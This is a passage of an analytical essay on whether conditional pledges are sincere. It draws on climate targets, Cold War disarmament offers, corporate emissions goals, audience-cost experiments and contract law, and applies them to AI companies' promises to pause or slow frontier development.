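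The European Commission kept the EU's higher, conditional target open and returned to its costs and benefits in a later staff paper. But the heads of all the member governments would have had to agree to the target, and Poland, which relied on coal, blocked joint statements in 2011 and 2012 that pointed towards deeper cuts. In 2014 EU leaders adopted a 40 percent target for 2030, with no higher, conditional figure.

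The EU's emissions then fell much further than it had unconditionally promised. They were about a quarter below 1990 levels by 2019 and roughly 31 percent below in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. The EU therefore reached its conditional target of 30 percent in the final year without adopting it. Keeping the larger pledge would have required more, because the target would have tightened the limits on power stations and factories throughout the decade. Still, the fall in emissions suggests that European leaders overestimated how much they would have to give up.

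I don't think the EU's pledge was insincere when its leaders made it. By 2010, though, several member governments were relieved to have a condition they could cite, and the others had no way under the pledge to overrule them.

### Australia's conditions and the official who judged them

Australia came closest to having its condition triggered. Kevin Rudd's Labor government set the terms for a 15 percent emissions cut in May 2009 and repeated them after Copenhagen. A few months later, Jotzo argued in *Yes we can …* that those terms had already been met, because major developing countries had committed to substantial restraint and rich countries had made commitments comparable to an Australian cut of that size.

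The government didn't agree that it had to go beyond 5 percent. It had separately announced that it would stay there until it had, among other things, more clarity about what other countries would do. The Australian Government (2013) was still telling UN negotiators that 5 percent was "the floor, not the ceiling". It also dismissed a forthcoming review of targets among the countries bound by the second phase of the Kyoto treaty, arguing that they produced less than 14 percent of global emissions and that a process limited to them wouldn't be "meaningful". That is a fair point about the climate, but a signer that wanted to avoid a partial deal would say the same thing.

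Unlike the other four signers, Australia had an independent official body that assessed whether its conditions had been met. The Labor government had created this body, the Climate Change Authority, to advise it on targets. The Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report*, published in February 2014, found that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met. It found the conditions for 15 percent unclear, with some elements met and others marginal, and those for 25 percent unmet.

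The Climate Change Authority recommended a 15 percent cut anyway, because it also had to consider the science, the costs and fairness. It would have added 4 percentage points carried over from beating Australia's first Kyoto target, for a total of 19 percent. In economic modelling based on the laws then in force, the larger target slowed annual growth in average income by 0.02 percent. Alternatively, the government could buy all the extra reductions abroad for between $200 million and $900 million over the period to 2020, which is less than $40 per Australian even at the higher figure. The Authority also thought a stronger target might encourage other countries to do more.

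By then Labor had lost power to Tony Abbott's conservative coalition, which was repealing the country's carbon price. Abbott had already said he wouldn't go further without binding commitments from other countries, a stricter condition than the original one for 15 percent. After the review, the government said it would not change the target, International Business Times reported in *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. In May, the Australian Government said it was "firmly committed" to 5 percent in its *Submission to the Ad-Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform* (2014).

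The government had also introduced legislation to abolish the Climate Change Authority, according to AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014). The Authority survived and repeated in a later report that Australia had met its conditions for going somewhat beyond 5 percent, but that finding also led to no action.

Abbott's refusal to keep Rudd's pledge doesn't clearly show that Rudd made it insincerely. Labor's decision to set up an independent adviser is some evidence that Labor was sincere. But other countries couldn't know in 2009 who would be in office when the condition was met, and the pledge didn't bind later governments. A chief executive's promise of a future pause has the same weakness.

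The conditions also annoyed the countries they were meant to encourage. International Business Times reported that Brazil had asked whether Australia intended to raise its unconditional target. At climate talks in Bonn in June 2014, developing countries said they were deeply disappointed by the conditions rich countries had attached to doing more, according to the Third World Network.

### Promises to cut more for money

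Climate plans under the Paris Agreement are called nationally determined contributions, and well over 100 countries have made part or all of theirs conditional on outside help, usually money, technology or training. Many give one figure for what they will do alone and a higher one for what they will do with support.

This practice is older than the agreement. Before Copenhagen, Indonesia announced that it would cut emissions by 26 percent on its own, or by up to 41 percent with international help. Mexico offered to cut 30 percent below its expected emissions if rich countries provided "adequate financial and technological support". "Adequate" creates the same difficulty as "comparable" did for the EU, because nobody knows how much money would trigger the pledge.

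Pieter Pauw and colleagues (2020) examined 168 national plans in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* and found that countries often defined their conditions poorly. They also found that the conditional parts of the plans would cost more than the entire $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised for climate projects of all kinds. A country that makes its larger cut conditional on full funding can therefore be fairly sure that it won't receive all the money.

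The UN Environment Programme estimates each year how much depends on these conditions. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2024* projected global emissions in 2030 of about 55 billion tonnes if countries carried out only their unconditional plans, and 51 billion if they carried out the conditional parts too. A path consistent with 2°C required about 41 billion. The 2025 edition projected warming this century of 2.5°C under the unconditional plans and 2.3°C with the conditional parts included. Funding the conditional parts would therefore help, but most of the gap would remain.

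There is a strong case that the conditions are fair. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments, including those of the rich countries, accepted that how much developing countries did would depend on the finance and technology they received. Jotzo noted in 2010 that the average Indian caused only about a tenth of the emissions of the average person in a rich country. A poor government that can afford a coal plant but not a solar plant isn't being evasive when it asks for the difference. The rich countries also promised to reach $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and got there two years late, and a signer is hardly to blame if its condition fails because those who were supposed to pay didn't.

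The case that some of the offers are inflated is also strong, and rests mostly on baselines. Many countries promise a percentage cut from their own estimate of what they would otherwise emit, and Jotzo warned that they might be tempted to exaggerate it. South Africa offered to cut its 2020 emissions to 34 percent below its baseline if it received support. The Commission's staff thought that baseline was probably a projection of about 800 million tonnes, while a Dutch model put the figure nearer 600 million. A 34 percent cut from 800 million leaves 528 million, so if the Dutch estimate was right, donors would have been paying for a cut of only about 12 percent.

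A country may have a fair claim to help and still ask for too much, as people do in most negotiations. The better test of its sincerity is whether it publishes specific, priced projects, because a donor can then pay for one and see whether the country builds it.

Payments have triggered some emissions cuts. In 2008 Norway promised Brazil up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation in the Amazon. It paid according to how much forest loss had already fallen, so it didn't have to rely on a promise of future cuts. Brazil could be paid without waiting for every rich country to join.

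In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, part of the Amazon rainforest and one of the most biologically diverse places in the world. In return he wanted $3.6 billion over 13 years, roughly half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The UN Development Programme ran the fund for these contributions. Larger donors would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador drilled.

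By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the target, although donors had promised more. Correa cancelled the offer, saying the world had failed Ecuador, and the state oil company began pumping in 2016.

Germany had shown early interest, but its development minister worried about paying a country to do nothing, and about how many other oil producers would ask for the same. Each donor could also leave the bill to the others, since everybody would benefit from the forest whoever paid. Critics suspected that Correa had wanted the oil all along, because his government prepared to drill while it was raising money. Those preparations are weak evidence, since a sincere government would also need a plan in case nobody paid. The refund certificates are better evidence that he was sincere, because they would have made it expensive to take the money and then drill.

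In 2023 about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park without payment, although a former president had said the country could afford to do so only with foreign money. The government has been slow to close the wells.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The EU's trouble with the word "comparable" also applies to AI. A company that promises to slow down once its rivals make a similar effort will have to decide what to compare, such as training runs, spending or the time between releases. Each measure favours a different company, and the signer can wait to see which measure lets it carry on. As in Australia, an outside judge can make it harder for a signer to pretend that a condition has not been met, but somebody still has to make the signer act on the verdict.

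Climate negotiators can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the accounting still left plenty of room for evasion. The Commission's staff calculated that generous rules on forests and unused Kyoto allowances could turn the rich countries' promised cut of 12 to 18 percent into anything from a 2 percent cut to a 3 percent rise. AI companies have no agreed unit. One candidate is perplexity, for which OpenAI published figures in November 2026, but it measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A dispute over whether China's laboratories had slowed down as much as America's would probably be worse than the one over China's emissions target.

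Emissions cuts can be partial. The EU could make a 20 percent cut alone and attach conditions only to the next 10 points, so the world got a smaller cut even when the conditions weren't met. A promise to halt all frontier training can't be split this way, but a promise to slow down can. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is therefore more like the EU's 20 percent than like a promise to support a global pause. The parallel is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so each tonne avoided helps a little. One AI company's restraint may achieve much less if another company builds a dangerous system anyway.

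Conditional climate pledges differ most from AI companies' pledges in how much a signer could lose. No country wins outright by emitting the most. The Commission estimated that if the EU raised its emissions cut to 30 percent while its competitors kept to their lowest pledges, most energy-intensive industries would lose only about 1 percent of their output. The leaders of AI companies believe that they could lose their place in the industry if they fall behind, and some believe that this could also endanger their country's security. They therefore have a better reason than Europe had to insist on a condition, but also a stronger motive to judge it unmet, as European governments did with only 0.2 percent of GDP at stake.

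## What happens when the other side accepts an offer meant to be refused?

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that American and Soviet negotiators used disarmament proposals to make each other look bad. Each side offered an attractive plan containing a "joker", a clause the other side could not accept, and then blamed the other side for refusing. These plans resembled insincere conditional pledges, because a joker is a condition that the proposer expects to fail. The other side usually refused, but in 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of the Western position, and the West backed away. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted an American offer that some of Ronald Reagan's officials had expected it to reject, and the two countries signed a treaty.

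### How a joker works

Nogee (1960) had described the method in *The Diplomacy of Disarmament*, two years before the book. A government would fill its plan with proposals that the public liked and add at least one "joker" that the other side would have to reject. It could then claim that the other side opposed disarmament altogether. When a joker stopped being useful, the government replaced it with another, so the two sides often seemed to be getting closer without reaching an agreement.

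One of Nogee's examples dates from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and control all work on atomic energy. He also wanted the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators. The Soviet Union was well known to oppose any change to the veto. Nogee thought the clause unnecessary, because the Western powers could have acted without the Council's approval under their right of self-defence. The Soviet Union replied with a joker of its own, an immediate ban on atomic weapons with no workable way to check compliance.

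A joker isn't always deliberate. Nogee allowed that the veto clause might have been a bargaining point, although the Americans never offered to drop it. He said other jokers might have come from unresolved disagreements within the government making the offer. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan that had no veto clause, wrote in his memoirs that Baruch's version contained provisions "almost certain to wreck any possibility of Russian acceptance", according to The New York Review of Books. Nogee also doubted that Congress would have gone along with the plan if the Russians had accepted it.

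### The Soviet reply of May 1955

Starting in 1954, diplomats from the United States, Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union negotiated privately in a UN subcommittee. The Western governments wanted to limit the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million troops each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to cut by a third, which would have preserved its large advantage in numbers.

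On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted the Western ceilings, an Anglo-French timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, and a single inspection body instead of two, according to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US arms control agency (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965). The delegation also proposed a ban on nuclear tests, and inspection posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said it all looked "too good to be true".

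Eight days later, over Soviet objections, the Western delegations adjourned the talks until after a summit in Geneva. At the summit in July, Western leaders didn't mention the proposals they had been pressing that spring. Dwight Eisenhower suggested instead that the two superpowers exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev came up to Eisenhower at the buffet afterwards and called the idea impractical and primarily a propaganda move.

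On 25 August Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would treat its earlier positions as "reserved and inactive". It would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them while it studied inspection, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955). Stassen announced this reservation to the subcommittee on 6 September.

The British Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker, who won the 1959 Nobel Peace Prize, gave the harshest account of the episode. "At the very moment the Russians became serious we ran away," he told the House of Commons in July 1957, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. He considered Moscow overwhelmingly to blame for the ten years of failure before May 1955, but he thought the diplomats should have started drafting a treaty as soon as the Soviet reply arrived.

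Others doubted that the Soviet reply was as good as it looked. Clemens and Griffiths point out that it left the inspectors' right of access unsettled, and that the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against violators in the Security Council. Soviet diplomats admitted that no inspector could be sure of finding hidden nuclear weapons, but still asked every country to abolish its nuclear weapons. They also wanted all foreign military bases closed by the end of 1957, which Nogee saw as a new joker because it would have meant dissolving NATO. In July the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, dropped the demand about bases but added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller countries, while NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

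The Western governments defended themselves mainly by pointing to inspection. In June the British government had called the Soviet change of position "an important step forward", but it wasn't sure that the control body would have adequate powers (Hansard, 1955). By November the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, was arguing that the West had offered its proposals only as part of an agreement with effective controls, which Moscow had not accepted (Hansard, 1955). His argument has some force, because the West had been asking for serious inspection since Baruch's plan.

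In 1956 the Americans rejected the ceiling of 1.5 million soldiers that they had once supported and proposed 2.5 million instead, a change that the difficulty of finding hidden bombs doesn't explain. Stassen said that the West had suggested the lower figure under conditions that the Soviet Union did not accept. Nogee gives a more practical reason, that the United States needed at least 2 million troops to staff its bases around the world. If so, it had been offering a ceiling that it couldn't meet without closing some bases, and Soviet refusals had spared it that choice. Macmillan's successor, Selwyn Lloyd, admitted to Noel-Baker in 1957 that the West "appeared to retreat" on troop levels. Lodge, the American representative at the UN, urged in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* that Stassen get the authority to lift the reservation, particularly for conventional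 forces.

Noel-Baker was therefore right that the West retreated, but it is harder to say whether the Russians had become serious. In April 1955 the West had asked for inspectors to have unrestricted access to any installation they needed to see. The Soviet plan limited them to sites still to be specified, and the May reply did not resolve that difference. The Soviet position also kept changing. In a United Nations (1956) record of the subcommittee's talks, a Western delegate says that Moscow had still not met the Western position on control and had dropped parts of its own May offer, including the link between nuclear and conventional disarmament.

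A smaller case followed in June 1957, when the Soviet Union agreed to let an international commission supervise a ban on nuclear tests, with control posts on Soviet territory. Western governments had insisted on supervision. The Americans accepted the idea "in principle" but added that both sides must also stop producing nuclear material for weapons, a condition Nogee calls the joker. Documents described in the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* suggest that proposals to stop this production were an integral part of Cold War propaganda. But fear of radioactive fallout made a test ban popular around the world, and in early 1959 the United States officially dropped the extra condition. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground.

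### The zero option

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach every capital in Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to base 572 American missiles there, starting in 1983, and huge protests followed. In what became known as the zero option, Reagan offered on 18 November 1981 to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types of missile.

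The Soviet Union would have had to scrap missiles carrying about 1,100 warheads. In return, as Time pointed out, it would have received a "paper" reduction in missiles that the United States hadn't deployed and, because of the protests, might never be able to. A year later, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said that the Soviets were "not naive people."

Some of Reagan's officials had counted on that answer. *Time* described Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a determined opponent of earlier arms treaties, as the zero option's champion inside the administration. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in History News Network, Perle recalled that his boss, Caspar Weinberger, was sceptical at first because he "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", which would have prevented the American deployment. Weinberger supported the offer after concluding that it would eventually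 lead to deployment. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Thomas Graham, an official at the US arms control agency, said the administration proposed the zero option to make sure the negotiations failed. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a former official remembered that people saw the offer as an attempt at sabotage.

Wittner reports that other officials denied this, and there is good evidence that Reagan himself meant the offer. He detested nuclear weapons, and at a summit in Reykjavik in 1986 he discussed abolishing all of them, which horrified several allies and some of his advisers. He would have had no reason to go so far in private if he had wanted only propaganda.

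The evidence about partial deals is less favorable. In the summer of 1982, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods outside Geneva. It would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe. Both governments rejected it, though in 1983 Reagan offered to accept equal numbers above zero as a temporary step.

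Reagan and Perle could therefore support the same sentence for opposite reasons. Calling a government's offer sincere or insincere can be misleading, because the people behind it may have different intentions. The same is true of a company, whose chief executive may want a pause that the board and investors are counting on never having to carry out.

### How the offer became a treaty

The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage included removing Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, Andrei Grachev, wrote that the officials who drafted this programme saw it in somewhat similar terms to the Americans who had drafted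 the zero option. So officials on both sides had helped write proposals they didn't expect the other side to accept, and their leaders then took those proposals seriously.

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to remove these missiles from Europe and let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev also insisted on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences. He then made a series of concessions, each of which removed another reason for the Americans to refuse. He dropped the condition on missile defences in February 1987, offered in April to give up shorter-range missiles as well, and offered in July to give up the remaining 100 warheads in Soviet Asia.

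Several people on the Western side then had misgivings about the zero option. Margaret Thatcher feared it would be a step towards a Europe without nuclear weapons, where the Soviet Union had more tanks and troops. NATO's commander, General Bernard Rogers, criticised the deal publicly. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger wrote in April 1987 that Washington should attach new conditions, including action on the imbalance in conventional forces. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, was reluctant to give up 72 older missiles that his forces operated with American warheads, but agreed in August.

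Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Gorbachev on 8 December 1987. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Accounts still differ on why Gorbachev accepted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* credits the American deployment, after which "the Soviets folded". *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014), a dissertation based on American, Soviet and European documents, puts more weight on new ideas in Moscow and personal relationships between the leaders. These explanations are compatible. Because of the deployment, Gorbachev could get existing missiles removed rather than planned ones cancelled, but his predecessors had faced the same missiles and walked out of the talks.

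### Why the West backed away in 1955 but not in 1987

The table compares the Western proposals that the Soviet Union largely accepted in 1955 with the zero option.

| | Western proposals, 1955 | Zero option, 1981–87 |
|---|---|---|
| How specific was the condition? | Exact troop ceilings, but no agreed standard for "effective" inspection | Three named types of missile, reduced to zero |
| How public was the offer? | Made in private talks, with transcripts published later | Made in a presidential speech and repeated for years |
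| Who could declare the condition met? | In practice, each Western government | Anyone could see that Gorbachev had accepted zero, though the two governments still had to agree on inspection |
| What would retreat have cost? | Some criticism from people who followed the talks closely | Reagan's credibility with allies who had taken the missiles despite mass protests |

Retreating in 1955 was easy because few people could tell that it had happened. Noel-Baker complained that the subcommittee published its minutes only about once a year, in batches of hundreds or thousands of pages that left out the documents under discussion. "Reserved and inactive" also sounds much milder than "withdrawn". By contrast, the German term for the zero option, *Nulllösung*, became West Germany's word of the year. If Reagan had refused his own offer in 1987, he would have proved the protesters right.

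In the model of a conditional pledge, this is the penalty for breaking a promise once it falls due, and a detail from the INF talks suggests that it mattered. In March 1987 the Americans proposed letting inspectors visit suspicious sites almost anywhere, at short notice. When the Soviet side proved willing to accept very intrusive inspections, the US government reduced its demands, partly because its intelligence agencies and weapons companies didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Few voters had heard of this proposal, and the government did keep the well-known promise it had made in the same negotiation.

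We can't tell from two cases which of the four differences in the table was decisive, because all four made retreat harder in 1987. Two other differences may have mattered more. Reagan wanted to get rid of the missiles, while Eisenhower's government had been rethinking its whole approach to disarmament. Gorbachev accepted far more than Soviet diplomats had in 1955, and he let inspectors in. The other side refused many other Cold War offers, so these two cases don't imply that half of all such offers become treaties.

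### Testing an AI company's pledge

A rival or a government that suspects an AI company's pledge is insincere can try to meet its condition. The Cold War cases suggest accepting in public, in the company's own words, and without adding demands. In 1955, Soviet diplomats asked Western governments to close their foreign bases, which gave those governments a respectable reason to hesitate. Gorbachev later made refusal harder by dropping one demand after another.

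No rival company could meet Dario Amodei's condition for supporting a pause, which is a verifiable global agreement that includes China. But Beijing could meet the part that most Americans doubt by announcing that it would stop its largest training runs for six months, and open the data centres to inspectors, if the United States did the same. Since Amodei has promised only to support a pause, journalists would need to ask whether Anthropic would stop training on the day the agreement took effect.

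Demis Hassabis's July proposal would be easier to test. It calls for an American standards body whose findings could trigger a joint slowdown. The US government could set up that body and give the labs legal permission to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic could say in advance that they would obey a finding against their own models. Google DeepMind would then have to say whether it would do the same.

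A new condition from the company doesn't prove bad faith. Inspection was a real problem in 1955, and it would be one for a pause in AI development. It helps to ask whether the company raised the problem before its rivals accepted, and whether it stands by the parts already agreed while it negotiates the rest. The United States failed to do the second in 1955, when it put its troop ceilings in reserve along with everything else. A company that had always demanded inspections could fairly insist on them, but one that asked only for its rivals' agreement, got it, and then demanded a guaranteed two-year lead would look much worse.

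Anyone who accepts an offer to test whether it is sincere has to be ready for the other side to follow through. If a lab accepts a rival's offer as a stunt, its own staff, regulators and customers may expect it to stop. When Soviet officials drafted Gorbachev's programme in 1986, they probably didn't imagine that their country would destroy more than 1,800 missiles within six years.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles regardless of what Perle had hoped for in 1981, and people worried about AI should also be content with a company that stops reluctantly. Delay is a harder problem than reluctance. The zero option took six years to become a treaty, and NATO deployed missiles for most of that time. A frontier developer could train many new models while it waited for somebody to accept its offer.

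## Do signers gain goodwill, and does anyone pay when nothing happens?

An insincere conditional pledge is worth making if it earns goodwill and nobody punishes the signer afterwards. The best evidence on both points comes from companies that set climate targets and then missed or stopped mentioning them.

### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their emissions by 2020, using the companies' reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before reaching it.

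| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Outcome appeared in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Target disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Companies sometimes drop a target to replace it with a more ambitious one, rather than to hide a failure. Finnair stopped mentioning its 2020 target and announced two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for companies whose disappeared targets covered their total emissions, and 63 percent of those companies would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, and journalists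 reported on three of them.

When the companies announced their targets, media sentiment about their environmental record improved, and so did their scores from two agencies that rate companies on the environment. Share prices didn't respond significantly. When companies missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty in share prices, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of shareholder proposals about the environment. Their checks found that neither the pandemic nor sympathy for companies with very ambitious targets explained this, although in one check, companies that had missed unambitious targets did get lower scores from one of the two agencies.

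Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose failures made headlines, fared worse. From the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares did about 6 and 4 percent worse than expected, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases can't show that the news caused the underperformance. All three companies whose failures reached the press had admitted them in their own reports, which only about a third of the failed companies did, so the press seems to have mostly punished companies for being honest.

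These targets had a date and a number, so anyone could check whether a company had missed them. A company that promises to stop if its rivals stop has no deadline to miss, so it should expect an even smaller penalty. But companies in the study with more press coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them quietly, and reporters watch the leading AI companies much more closely than most manufacturers.

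### Reactions to the September statements

The AI labs got some credit immediately. The day after Dario Amodei's September essay, Berkowitz wrote that the four biggest labs had decided to put safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost", though none had yet given anything up. But the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that nobody seemed willing to slow the race.

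Calling for a slowdown was also popular. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls, four of them taken in the weeks after the statements. CBS News and YouGov found that 55 percent of adults wanted American AI companies to slow down or stop, while 37 percent preferred the current pace. Quinnipiac found 77 percent support, but its question offered a stop or slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to agree with. In a third poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten people in that poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

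These questions were about AI, not about whether the leaders' statements had improved people's opinion of the labs. A Fox News poll in January had already found that 59 percent thought AI was moving too quickly, so the labs were agreeing with the public more than persuading it.

In an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab, more than three in four young Americans said they didn't trust Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). About 70 percent distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei did slightly worse than Zuckerberg even though Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause two months earlier, while Zuckerberg had complained in July about his rivals' gloom. The survey doesn't measure how much people would have trusted Amodei if Anthropic had kept quiet, and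 some respondents may not have known who he was. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a company can easily win public trust by talking about restraint.

The statements also annoyed some powerful people, including Donald Trump, who rejected a slowdown, complained about "negative forces" behind such calls, and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. A company that wanted only goodwill would have had reason not to provoke a president who can influence its contracts, its exports and the rules it must follow. This is modest evidence that the labs meant some of what they said. A cynic could answer that the labs were looking ahead to the midterm elections. Hendrix notes that Democrats were using the administration's resistance to AI regulation against it in those races.

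The stock market can't settle the question, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September.

### Does the public punish broken commitments?

In political science, an audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by breaking a public commitment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Approval of the US president was 16 percentage points lower when he threatened to send troops and then didn't than when he said from the start that the United States would stay out.

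A pledge to pause AI development is a promise not to do something, so a later experiment is more relevant. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2014) used a similar story with 2,226 Americans recruited online, but in some versions the president broke a promise to stay out. In others, he cited new information to explain his change of course, and military experts agreed with him. The table shows the percentage who approved of how he handled the situation.

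| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Approval was 12 points lower for a president who promised to stay out but sent troops than for one who threatened to send troops and did. It was 22 points lower for a president who threatened to send troops but stayed out than for one who promised to stay out and did. So people punished both kinds of inconsistency, but punished the broken promise of restraint less.

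When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking the promise to stay out shrank to a statistically insignificant 2 points, and the president who abandoned his threat became more popular than one who had never made it. An AI company that wanted to escape a pledge could probably find new information too, such as a reassuring safety test or a report that a Chinese laboratory was catching up. If customers and regulators responded as these respondents did, they would barely penalize the company for breaking its word.

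In both experiments, the president threatened to act "if the attack continued". It always did, so respondents judged a leader who broke a conditional commitment after its condition had been met. The promise of restraint had no stated condition. Levy and colleagues suspect that people heard an unspoken "at this time" in it, and that the threat's clearer trigger made the inconsistency easier to see. This suggests that leaders may be punished less for breaking a vague pledge than a precise one.

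Neither experiment included a leader who promised restraint on a condition, privately expected the condition to fail, and was relieved when it did. Such a leader would do nothing that contradicted his promise, so respondents could punish him only if they learned what he had been thinking, which voters and customers rarely do. The surveys also concerned presidents and wars, whereas a company's customers can't vote out its chief executive, although its staff can leave. The 2014 sample was also much younger than the American population.

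### What became of the 2023 White House commitments

AI companies have made promises that didn't depend on what their rivals did, and researchers have checked some of these promises. In 2023, 15 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for ignoring the commitments, and the White House set up no system for checking whether they complied.

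In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from the companies that each had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the researchers' cut-off date. Companies did worst at securing their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which give anyone who steals them the model itself. The average score on that commitment was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

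A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, and some of the signers mostly don't build models of their own. The scores also don't measure how much the companies would have done without signing. So 47 percent is not how often AI companies break their word. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored at least 60 percent.

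The study shows how hard it is to hold a company to a voluntary promise even when the promise applies immediately. Wang and colleagues at least had actions to look for. If they had scored a pledge to pause once every rival paused, a company working hard for a joint pause would have got the same mark as one hoping to avoid it.

### Contracts with hopeless conditions

Judges have long dealt with promises like these. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, has three relevant rules. They depend on consideration, the value that each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. American courts usually won't enforce a promise made for nothing, but one promise can be consideration for another.

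Under section 76, a conditional promise is not consideration if the person making it knows at the time that the condition cannot occur. Suppose a merchant promises a carpenter $1,000 if a certain ship comes home, and the carpenter promises to mend the merchant's roof in return. If the merchant already knows that the ship has sunk, his promise is not consideration, and the carpenter doesn't have to mend the roof.

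Section 76 excludes a conditional promise as consideration only if the person making it knows the condition cannot be met. A fire insurer's promise is good consideration even though most houses never burn down, because a small chance of a large payment is worth something. An AI executive who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a global pause is in the same position under section 76. Amodei has called a global agreement very unlikely, but he has never called it impossible.

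Section 77 deals with illusory promises, such as "We will slow down if we feel like it", which let the speaker choose whether to do anything. A pledge can come close to this if its signer decides whether the condition has been met, but courts often uphold such promises by requiring the signer to judge honestly. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could get leases that satisfied him. The landowner backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing. California's Supreme Court disagreed, because the developer had to judge the leases in good faith. If OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival were part of a contract, a court could ask whether OpenAI had judged the rival honestly.

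Section 245 covers a party who helps to make the condition fail. If someone agrees to buy a house provided that they get a mortgage, and then never applies for one, they generally can't use the missing mortgage to get out of the deal. Similarly, a lab that had contracted to pause if a competitor signed an agreement, and then secretly persuaded the competitor not to sign, might have to pause anyway. But the rule applies only if the lab's conduct breached the contract, for instance the duty to act in good faith. It also doesn't apply if the lab can show that the competitor would have refused regardless, as a company accused of undermining talks with China would try to do.

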